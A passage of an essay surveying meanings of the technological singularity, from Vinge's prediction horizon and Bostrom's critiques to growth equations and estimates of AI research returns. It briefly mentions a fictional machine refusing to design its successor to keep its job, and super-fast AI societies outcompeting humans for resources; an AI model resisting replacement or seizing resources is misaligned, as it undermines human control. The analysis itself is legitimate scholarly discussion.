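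Vinge believed that thinking about strong superhumanity would produce "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world". That is an odd phrase for a writer who thought that world was unknowable. His remarks about communication and merging selves are guesses of this sort. He conceded more in a 1998 reply to critics.

### Whose foresight?

In 1997 Dan Clemmensen, on a mailing list, defined the singularity in what he took to be Vinge's sense, as the point "past which prediction becomes meaningless". Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that this made the singularity "observer-moment relative". Under Clemmensen's definition, the singularity would not occur for Bostrom if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if technical change accelerated immensely and computing power grew explosively. Bostrom preferred to use "singularity" for the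 acceleration, whether or not anyone could predict the result, and suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon". He hoped the new name would make people less likely to treat the concept as a reason to stop thinking. Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, had given a similar warning in an after-dinner speech.

In his message, Clemmensen relied on a prediction about the period after the singularity, although by his own definition prediction had no meaning there. He feared that somebody would one day design "evil goo", and thought the only way past the danger was to bring about the singularity first. This plan makes sense only if a world past the singularity could cope better with goo.

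A concept can depend on an observer and still be useful. Whether a shout is out of earshot, for example, depends on who is listening and where they stand. Vinge's 1993 essay mentions the observer, describing the change as a throwing away of all the previous rules "from the human point of view". Those words are missing from *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly changed version published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Bostrom's objection is stronger against speaking of *the* singularity as one event on one date, because different people's foresight would end at different times.

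Vinge's defenders could answer that the observer is humanity at its best, using every method that unaided people could devise, rather than any particular person. Campbell's "neither can anyone else" is a claim of this kind. The singularity would then no longer depend on whether Bostrom or Clemmensen was doing the forecasting. But a single good forecast from anyone would refute the claim, and it would be very hard to confirm. Grading a forecaster's predictions is enough to show that the forecaster failed, but not that nobody could have succeeded, which would require ruling out methods that nobody has tried.

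Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the debates of the 1990s, drew the opposite lesson and defined the concept relative to an observer. He pointed out that every prediction is somebody's estimate of particular quantities a certain time ahead. He therefore preferred the term "Concept Horizon", which implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a shifting position. In his view most people had already passed their horizon by 1998, because nobody had an adequate model of how technology and society were changing each other, and most people had never tried to make one. Large research organizations, with better models, might still come to understand the whole system more accurately than anyone before them.

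### Three claims in one word

In 1998 Bostrom separated three claims in Vinge's writing. Verticality is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that people will create superhuman AI. Unpredictability is the claim that there is a point beyond which people can predict practically nothing. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition of the singularity. If technology raced ahead and superintelligence arrived but forecasts still worked, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had misjudged.

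Bostrom was right to call this a purely verbal question, because the answer would change nothing about the world. But two people who answer it differently can watch the same events and disagree about whether the singularity has happened. The table compares three simple tests, each based on one of the claims, with a definition that requires all of them.

| What happens | Test: greater minds exist | Test: prediction fails | Test: change runs away | All three required |
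|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, very rapid change, forecasts still work | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence, slow change, forecasts fail | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Very rapid change without greater minds, forecasts still work | No | No | Yes | No |
| A ruinous war, after which forecasts fail | No | Yes | No | No |
| Superintelligence, very rapid change, forecasts fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

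Only the last outcome satisfies every test. Clemmensen's definition also includes the war, which the horizon sense excludes. The horizon sense can still include the second outcome, in which change is slow.

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made Unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He understood it as the claim that people not only know little about the world after the singularity but cannot know more. Anyone who fully believed this would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a good way rather than a bad one, since they could not tell which present actions would help. Vinge partly admits this problem when he writes that people are free to set the initial conditions, as someone may choose how to start an avalanche, but that it may not be clear what "the right guiding nudge" is.

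Before his survey of nine meanings, Sandberg used a shorter list of three. In the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when the curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which the world becomes too strange for people to predict or understand much of it. Only the Wall is mainly about what people know. An inflexion point need not affect foresight. In the standard equation for such growth, which Sandberg uses in the later survey, progress is fastest when knowledge reaches half its eventual maximum. Anyone who knew the maximum, the present level and the growth rate could calculate the date in advance.

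Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it so often ended discussion. People would say that nothing could be predicted about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might say that something was the will of God. His later survey defines the prediction horizon more broadly than Vinge would have accepted, because either rapid change or superhuman intelligence may cause it. For Vinge, rapid change without superhuman intelligence would produce only the unabsorbed glut.

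### The view from outside and from inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asks what a singularity would be like for two kinds of observer. Outsiders are ordinary humans, who still think at the usual speed, and insiders are software minds that take part in the acceleration.

Hutter first imagines a society of insiders that turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. Outsiders would soon be unable to follow its affairs. For a while they could make recordings and play them back slowly, but they would fall further behind. If the insiders lived a thousand times faster, one day of their history would take nearly three years to watch at human speed. Eventually the recording equipment would become too slow too, and outsiders could measure only coarse statistical properties. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw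 with intelligence, because he argues that an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks the same as random noise.

Here the outsiders lose the ability to understand the present, which is different from losing the ability to predict. A person who understood none of the insiders' conversation might still forecast how much electricity they would use next year. Hutter's second case includes a fairly definite forecast about minds that the outsiders could not understand. If the insiders keep taking over more matter, outsiders will have to compete with them for resources and will probably lose. The outsiders may flee for a time, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape.

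To an insider, things might seem quite ordinary. If a virtual world and everyone in it speed up by the same factor, nobody inside can feel the difference, because their clocks speed up too. Hutter expects such a society to have new inventions, fashions and art, as human societies do. An insider may still be making plans for the coming week when outsiders can no longer say anything useful about it.

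Hutter then asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. In the growth sense it could have, because an instrument could count the computations whether or not anyone felt them speed up. In the horizon sense the answer depends on whose foresight is meant. Outsiders might also become insiders through one of Vinge's four routes, the connection of brains to computers. Hutter expects the artificial part of such a mind to dominate until the person has in effect moved inside.

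### An event horizon or a horizon at sea

The usual metaphor for Vinge's view is the event horizon. According to LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts ideas about the singularity into three schools and names Vinge's after this metaphor. The event horizon of a settled black hole stays where it is whatever a distant observer does, whereas the horizon at sea depends on the viewer. A sailor whose eyes are 2 metres above the water can see about 5 kilometres, and one at the top of a 20-metre mast can see about 16. The horizon recedes as fast as the ship sails, so the crew never reaches it. The crew of another ship on that horizon will notice nothing unusual there.

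These pictures lead to different expectations about how far ahead people can forecast. Suppose that in 2026 people can forecast some questions ten years ahead, as far as 2036. If the limit moves forward with them, like the horizon at sea, then in 2031 they will be able to forecast as far as 2041. If the limit is a wall fixed at 2036, they will be able to forecast only five years ahead in 2031 and one year ahead in 2035. Better forecasting, like a taller mast, would let people see past 2036 in the first case but not in the second.

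Vinge compared the singularity to a shock wave in a fast-moving fluid, which "moves closer as we accelerate". He reported that radical new ideas had once taken decades to become commonplace but now seemed to take about eighteen months, which he considered a symptom of the singularity's approach. He admitted that this might only mean he was losing his imagination as he got older.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that the singularity recedes as we approach it. He wrote the essay in 2006 and reposted it twenty years later because he still thought the singularity was "a traveling mirage". Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years, whatever the starting year. So at any date, the growth ahead looks much steeper than the growth behind. Kelly adds that people inside a great transition do not notice it. He imagines a cave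 dweller trying to convince the others around a fire that they have just begun to use language.

Kelly's arithmetic is right for steady exponential growth, but some curves, such as 1/(T − t), reach infinity on a fixed date that does not depend on when people look. His argument is also about the shape of a curve, whereas Vinge's wall depends on the arrival of a particular kind of mind. "Mirage" would describe the singularity well if it were only fast progress, but poorly if, from some definite day, the most capable minds on Earth were no longer human.

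Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that the metaphor referred to an event horizon, not a point of infinity. He agreed with Kelly that the singularity was not a discrete event. He wrote that seeing past it was "difficult rather than impossible" because people could infer what lay beyond, as they can for the inside of a black hole. This keeps Vinge's image but gives up most of his claim that the future beyond the singularity is opaque.

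The metaphors are more alike for a traveller than they first appear. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, points out that to somebody falling into a black hole, the event horizon always seems to be further down. People might likewise pass the point in time that an earlier generation called the singularity and still see it ahead of them. The falling traveller, however, has crossed the event horizon and cannot go back.

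### Forecasts from beyond the event horizon

On 10 June 2025 Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with the words "We are past the event horizon". The rest of the essay contains many forecasts, several with dates, though it should contain none if an event horizon is a limit on foresight. Altman expected that 2026 would likely bring systems able to reach novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. By 2030, he predicted, one person could get far more done than in 2020. He also expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" during the 2030s, and said the cost of intelligence should eventually fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses.

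Uncertainty about the future depends on what is being predicted as well as how far away it is. Altman finds it hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, and guesses that they might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonize space the next. Yet he has "no doubt" that people a thousand years from now will feel their jobs are important and satisfying. He evidently thinks he can foresee human feelings much further ahead than scientific discoveries. This could be reasonable, because people's need to feel useful may change far more slowly than their knowledge of physics. But his forecast also assumes that people and jobs will still exist in a thousand years.

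In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that one of Altman's nearer forecasts, that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, predicts little more than that people will be alive. People did these things in 1000 BCE, and a forecaster using the base rate would give them a probability close to 100% every decade, so the forecast does not demonstrate foresight. It is informative only to someone who thinks that superintelligence might kill everyone, and Altman gives no argument that would persuade such a person. Mowshowitz also notes that the bolder forecasts, for 2026 and 2027, depend on what counts as a "novel insight" or a real-world task.

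Altman uses the term "event horizon," but his other images describe Kelly's horizon at sea rather than a wall. He writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit" and that the dark areas are receding fast. He also says that "from a relativistic perspective" the singularity happens bit by bit, and that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

Altman cites the calm of 2025 as some support for his view, remarking that being close to superintelligence was much less weird than it seemed it should be. Mowshowitz rightly replies that the world becomes strange when superintelligence is built, not when people are close to building it. Vinge tied the loss of foresight to minds greater than human, and Altman wrote only that people were close to building one. A calm year before such a mind exists is therefore as consistent with the loss of foresight Vinge described as with a gentle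 singularity.

An event horizon is also a point of no return, and that may be what Altman had in mind. Hutter uses the image this way when he compares society to a spaceship that could in principle escape a black hole but lacks the engines. Fortune (2025) understood Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's essay is more cautious. He writes that AI already helps people build better AI, but he calls this only a "larval version" of self-improvement because no system yet rewrites its own code entirely on its own. He also writes that scientists report being two or three times more productive than before, and that robots may one day build other robots. This evidence concerns how fast things are changing, not whether people can see where the change will lead.

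## The singularity as runaway growth

A singularity in the sense of runaway growth depends on how fast machines improve, not on what anyone can foresee, so historians could confirm afterwards from test records that one had happened.

### Machines that design better machines

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the classic argument for expecting runaway growth in machine intelligence. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention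 people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines almost by definition. But the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take.

Good considered whether the machine would cooperate. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical but, without offering a calculation, thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would then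 buy ultraintelligence.

Good confidently predicted the explosion but admitted that he could not foresee what the machines would build. "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" he wrote of the later designs.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in three premises. He uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion itself. He sets aside a looser sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and a stricter one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite.

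1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or ban prevents capable systems from using their abilities.

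The second premise depends on whether people build the first human-level AI with a method they can keep improving to produce more intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that biological reproduction is not such a method, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain in software may not be one either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, as engineers can improve the algorithm or extend the training.

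The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers a case in which the gains halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%. He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system and for enough generations, perhaps a hundred, to reach superintelligence.

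Chalmers also shows that the argument works without a single measure of intelligence, as long as one ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and is linked to whatever else people care about. That link may be strong for science and weak for wisdom, so an explosion in programming ability would not necessarily cause one in everything else.

### The growth equation

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips, and chip speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast on the new chips, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. These intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

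A simple equation covers this case and slower ones:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

Here x is the level of capability, t is time in years and k sets the initial pace. The number a measures how strongly current capability helps or hinders further progress. The table starts from x = 1 with k = 0.02, so growth begins at 2% a year in every column.

| Year | a = −1: x = 1 + 0.02t | a = 0: x = e^(0.02t) | a = 1: x = 1/(1 − 0.02t) |
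|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 49 | 1.98 | 2.7 | 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.7 | Infinite |

When a is zero, capability grows by a constant percentage, which is exponential growth. When a is negative, the percentage falls as capability rises, and at −1 growth is linear. When a is positive, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. With a = 1, the doublings take 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on, for a total of 50 years. For any positive a, capability becomes infinite in year 1/(a·k), which is year 100 if a is 0.5 and year 500 if a is 0.1.

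The three columns are nearly identical at year 5, so someone with only five years of data could not tell from the curve whether it would explode. They would need to know something about the process that produced it.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses the same equation to model AI taking over its own design from humans. While humans design AI, their intelligence stays constant and AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches human intelligence, it takes over the design work and *a* becomes 1. In the paper's example, AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months. It reaches the human level after about ten years and infinity about two years later.

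No real machine can become infinitely capable, because its energy and matter are finite. Kendiukhov accepts this and treats the infinity as an idealization that marks a change of regime. Any formula that reaches infinity on a certain date must stop being accurate by then. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls an example from 1960, when researchers fitted a curve of this type to world population and found that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed from about 1970, and the world has a little over eight billion people in 2026.

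Chalmers points out that the limits physics places on intelligence may be far above the human level, which leaves room for runaway growth before it levels off.

### Kurzweil's date

The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates the singularity by extending past trends. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) reports that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Because the rate of exponential growth was also growing, Kurzweil calls the pattern double exponential. He describes the singularity as the nearly vertical part of the curve, but says that growth rates "remain finite". This is consistent with Kendiukhov's equations, since a double exponential curve has a finite value at every date.

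AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Ray Kurzweil arrived at 2045 as the date of the singularity in his 2005 book. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. By the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world to spend $10¹² a year on computing, so that one year's new machines would match the computing power of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second, giving a year's new machines a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He reserved "singularity" for this later stage because he did not consider the change in the early 2030s profound enough.

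AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion, and why matching all of humanity every year would not already be disruptive. But the choice of threshold makes only a modest difference to the date. On Kurzweil's figures, the amount of computing that $1,000 buys grows a billionfold in roughly 13 years, so a threshold of a million would bring the singularity forward by four or five years.

Software is a bigger gap in the calculation. Kurzweil expected researchers to learn to program a mind by studying the brain, because brain scans were improving exponentially. AI Impacts notes that he never compared the pace of this work with the pace of hardware progress. Today's leading systems came from machine learning rather than from copying brains, so even if his dates turn out to be right, it will not be for the reasons he gave.

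Kurzweil has kept to these dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts that AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. He therefore expects the singularity about 16 years after AGI.

### When improvements get harder

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson criticized a common picture of the explosion, in which an engineer makes itself 1% smarter and then uses the extra intelligence to do so again, faster. This assumes the task stays equally hard. If the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, each later one will take more work. Hanson observed that average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had also made chip designers far more capable, but the designs had become harder too, so the number of transistors on a chip kept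 doubling at the same rate, a pattern known as Moore's law.

Thorstad also cites figures from other fields. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch, and argues that machines would face the same difficulty. He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow the process further, and that such a strong claim about growth needs very strong evidence.

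He also disputes the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they could design, namely "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that Turing worked in the earliest days of computing, when plenty of easy discoveries remained, and that many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. These objections show that Chalmers has not established the thesis as a general law, although the restricted version needs it to hold for only a limited number of generations.

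Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had warned that an explosion on one measure of intelligence could disappear on another, and the gains here look linear largely because of the scale chosen.

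The chip figures also suggest a reply to Hanson and Thorstad. Moore's law continued despite falling research productivity because companies devoted far more people and money to it. In an intelligence explosion, better machines would supply the extra researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this case with a model that includes the growing difficulty of discoveries and the duplication of work when many researchers work in parallel. Even in its conservative scenario, total research effort rises ten-millionfold in the decade after AI reaches the human level. Progress would accelerate if research effort grew faster than the problems got harder.

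### Measuring the returns to AI research

Economists express this balance as r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the efficiency of AI software twice. More efficient software lets the same computers run more automated researchers. When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, so growth accelerates. At exactly 1 the pace is constant, and below 1 it slows.

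Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with earlier ones:

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly from the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

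All but one of the ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the language-model estimate, argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the available measures of research effort and results are very imperfect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may come from better training data, or from a few innovations that matter more as models get larger.

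Tadepalli also argues that an explosion must pass two tests. Efficiency must rise fast enough to keep adding automated researchers, and AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people do not slow down the rest of the work. The estimated return is 1.07 on the first test and 3.45 on the second, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws passed both tests. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and the model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments.

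In the same model, the long-run value of a in the growth equation is r − 1 times a positive number that reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. An r above 1 therefore produces explosive growth, but a value barely above 1 would make little difference for a long time. If that positive number is 1, an r of 1.07 makes a equal to 0.07. With k = 0.02, x would then be about 2.8 at year 50, compared with 2.7 for exponential growth, and would not reach infinity until after year 700. AI software improves much faster than 2% a year, which would shorten the wait, but early growth would still be close to exponential.

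Higher values of r lead to faster acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had fully automated its own research, and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. But Chan and colleagues add that a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that last for months could slow this down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reaches a similar range by simulation. Averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times faster and might be more than ten times faster, but not thirty times faster without a major change in how AI works.

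The process Good described has partly begun. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

### Why the strong claims conflict

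Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave each of his three schools a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the past understates future change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds greater than human will make the future far stranger | Nobody can predict the future once such minds exist |
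| Intelligence explosion (Good) | More intelligent minds can improve intelligence further | Each improvement sets off more than one other, and capability surges far past the human level |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, using Moore's law to predict the computers of 2099 assumes that we can foresee what happens after greater-than-human AI arrives, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. It also assumes that progress will continue at its old pace once machines replace people as the designers, whereas the strong explosion claim implies that progress will speed up. The strong explosion claim also conflicts with the strong event-horizon claim, because it predicts what happens after greater-than-human minds exist.

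Vinge could date the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence without contradicting himself, because the date falls on the near side of his wall. Kurzweil's 2045 is different, because he expects AI to match people at everything by 2029 and still extends the curve another 16 years. His position is consistent because he rejects the strong event-horizon claim, as he does in his reply to Kelly.

Kendiukhov uses a formula to date the singularity and says that forecasts beyond it will be impossible. But in his illustration, machines overtake their human engineers about two years before the formula reaches infinity. He can calculate the date only by assuming he knows how quickly machines more intelligent than he is will improve themselves during those two years.

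## The view that foresight fades but never stops

Some people expect machines to surpass human minds but see no reason for that to put a special limit on foresight. They think forecasts will grow vaguer, as forecasts of distant events always do, but will still be better than guesses. Robin Hanson brought many of them together in 1998. He records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and that 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and the argument continued for two weeks that September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed the long-term future of technology. Brin, Broderick and colleagues republished eight of the comments in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013).

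Vinge remarked that his earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind. Hanson's contributors objected more often to Vinge's claim that minds greater than human would be unknowable.

### Ordinary difficulty and a special date

In July 1998, before the exchange began, Hanson pressed members of the mailing list to say exactly what they meant when they claimed that the singularity would make prediction hard. Any forecast becomes harder as the time between the forecast and the event grows, and no singularity is needed to explain that. The stronger claim is that forecasting across some special time is harder than the length of the gap alone would suggest.

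People could test this claim by comparing forecasts with the same lead time, the interval between a forecast and the event it concerns. Suppose greater minds arrive in 2035. If ten-year forecasts made in 2030 turn out much worse than ten-year forecasts made in 2010 on similar questions, that would be evidence of a special limit on foresight at 2035. If they turn out about as good, there was no such limit.

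Hanson expected foresight to fade without a sharp break. In his comment on Vinge, he wrote that vision "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", though he granted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat. His disagreement with Vinge is therefore partly one of degree, because a thick enough fog hides as much as a wall does. Hanson used an argument about what people can understand to support his view that greater minds would thicken the fog only a little.

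### What a goldfish lacks

Vinge had compared people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that this comparison places all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none can understand anything much higher up. He thought it mattered far more whether a creature can think abstractly at all. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Because people can think abstractly, Hanson expected them to understand a good deal about minds more able than their own.

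Damien Sullivan, another contributor, made the same point by comparing machines. An old computer and a new one differ in speed and memory, but a wristwatch is a different kind of machine from both. Sullivan believed that greater minds would differ from human ones only in the way a new computer differs from an old one.

The comparison holds only for people with unlimited time and paper. A computer can do a billion steps of a calculation in about a second, while a person working by hand at one step a second would need about 32 years. Hanson (1998) writes in *Incomprehensible Minds* that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important. But a forecast has a deadline, and a group of people cannot divide up steps that depend on one another.

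Hanson also thought that if understanding the new minds required new concepts, people could have these explained to them or develop them on their own. He pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. This is a good reply to the claim that greater minds would stay incomprehensible forever, but a weaker one to the claim that people cannot foresee what such minds will do, because a concept explained in 2050 cannot improve a forecast made in 2040. A bright medieval monk could perhaps have learned radio theory from a patient teacher, but he could not have predicted broadcasting without one.

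More practically, Hanson proposed imagining a "zoo of possible minds", using what psychologists and computer scientists already know. Forecasters could then ask when each kind of mind would become possible, who would want to build it, and which kinds would outcompete the others. He later wrote a book this way. The zoo would be useless only if the important minds were ones that nobody can now imagine, and they appeared before people had built many of the imaginable ones.

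The 1998 comments offer a small test of whether people can rank such possibilities sensibly. Bostrom wrote that, given powerful enough hardware, people might reach superintelligence through methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms or, less probably, through "classical AI", which relies on explicit rules and symbols. Neural networks did produce today's leading systems. Hanson's example of a relatively smart program was CYC, a collection of common-sense facts that people entered largely by hand, and that approach fell behind. Bostrom picked the more successful approach and Hanson did not, but both were forecasting how greater minds would be built rather than what those minds would do.

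### Predicting without understanding

People might predict a greater mind without understanding it, as a dog predicts its owner's return from work. Finney (1998), another member of the list, took up the comparison between people and insects and asked what insects can predict. A butterfly has no idea what a human being is, but it treats large animals as threats and flies away, which is often the right response. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people. Finney concluded that people might likewise make simple, correct predictions about posthuman behaviour while missing nearly all of the thought behind it.

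The trouble is that insects got their rules from natural selection, which fitted the butterfly's instincts to large animals over millions of years, as butterflies with worse instincts died. People would meet a superintelligence without any such history. Insects also do badly when people do something new. No instinct prepared them for the first chemical sprays, and the survivors' descendants became resistant only after a great many insects had died.

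Sullivan argued that companies are already superhuman in what they can produce, and he had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. Yet an analyst who could not design a wing might forecast next year's aircraft deliveries quite well, because a company publishes its orders and consists of people with familiar motives. To forecast what a superintelligence would do, the analyst would need some substitute for that knowledge.

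### Bostrom's three predictions

Bostrom had complained that Vinge's admirers treated unpredictability as part of the singularity's definition. He tried to show that the singularity was not wholly unpredictable by making some predictions about it. The boldest was that a superintelligence would start to colonize space in a sphere whose surface moved outward at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the sphere would reach a star 100 light years away after 200 years.

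He set this against Vinge's explanation for the apparent emptiness of the universe. In Wired's 1995 interview *Singular Visionary*, Vinge said that advanced civilizations could be too weird for anyone to interact with. Bostrom thought they would be hard to miss. But if superintelligences usually expand and have arisen often, one should have reached Earth by now, so Bostrom's prediction requires them to be rare, young, or very far away. Vinge conceded in 1998 that civilizations destroying themselves would explain the silence better than the singularity does.

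Bostrom next predicted that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. An agent that wants more of something and has limited means will tend to use less of a resource as it becomes more expensive, however clever the agent is. Economists predict firms' behaviour in this way even though they can't predict what the firms will invent. Bostrom suspected, however, that there might not be several competitors.

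Yudkowsky, also a contributor, attacked the assumptions behind this kind of forecast. He argued that ideas about how agents behave come from evolution, familiar physics and games among mortals, and that none of these foundations would survive. He questioned whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would even be more than one distinguishable agent. He proposed a strict test: anyone arguing about life after the singularity should be able to program the argument into an AI that starts with no human assumptions.

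The test is fair, and some forecasts pass it. "They will grow tired of fighting" fails because it relies on human psychology, but "They will trade if both gain from it" passes because it needs only two agents, some scarcity and the ability to keep a bargain, all of which a programmer could write down. Clemmensen raised a similar objection to a paper in which Hanson mathematically derived predictions about behaviour after the singularity, calling it well reasoned but based on unsupported assumptions about the structure and motives of a superintelligence. Such predictions therefore describe what to expect if the assumptions hold, and people can then argue about how likely the assumptions are.

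Bostrom called his third and most ambitious idea the track hypothesis. It runs as follows:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what they value.
2. A superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values merely because it was intelligent.
3. Its technology would give it great power to make the world match those values.
4. The world would therefore move towards whichever state contains as much as possible of what it values, and stay there.

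Forecasters could then list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and treat each as leading to a different end state. Bostrom's absurd example was a machine whose only purpose is to turn as much of the universe's matter as possible into park benches. He thought the only obstacle to such a machine was that it is hard to see why anyone would choose to build it.

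The hypothesis depends heavily on the builders giving the superintelligence the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that it could end up with unintended values, but treated this as the result of a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, the list of tracks has to include values that nobody would choose, which makes it too long to be much help. The hypothesis is also less useful if several superintelligences with different values share power, because the outcome would then depend on how they bargain or fight.

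Bostrom admitted that even on a known track, people might be unable to work out which physical arrangement would contain the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in such a world would be like. In that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But people might still correctly predict that the universe would fill up with pleasure rather than park benches.

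### Limits that bind any mind

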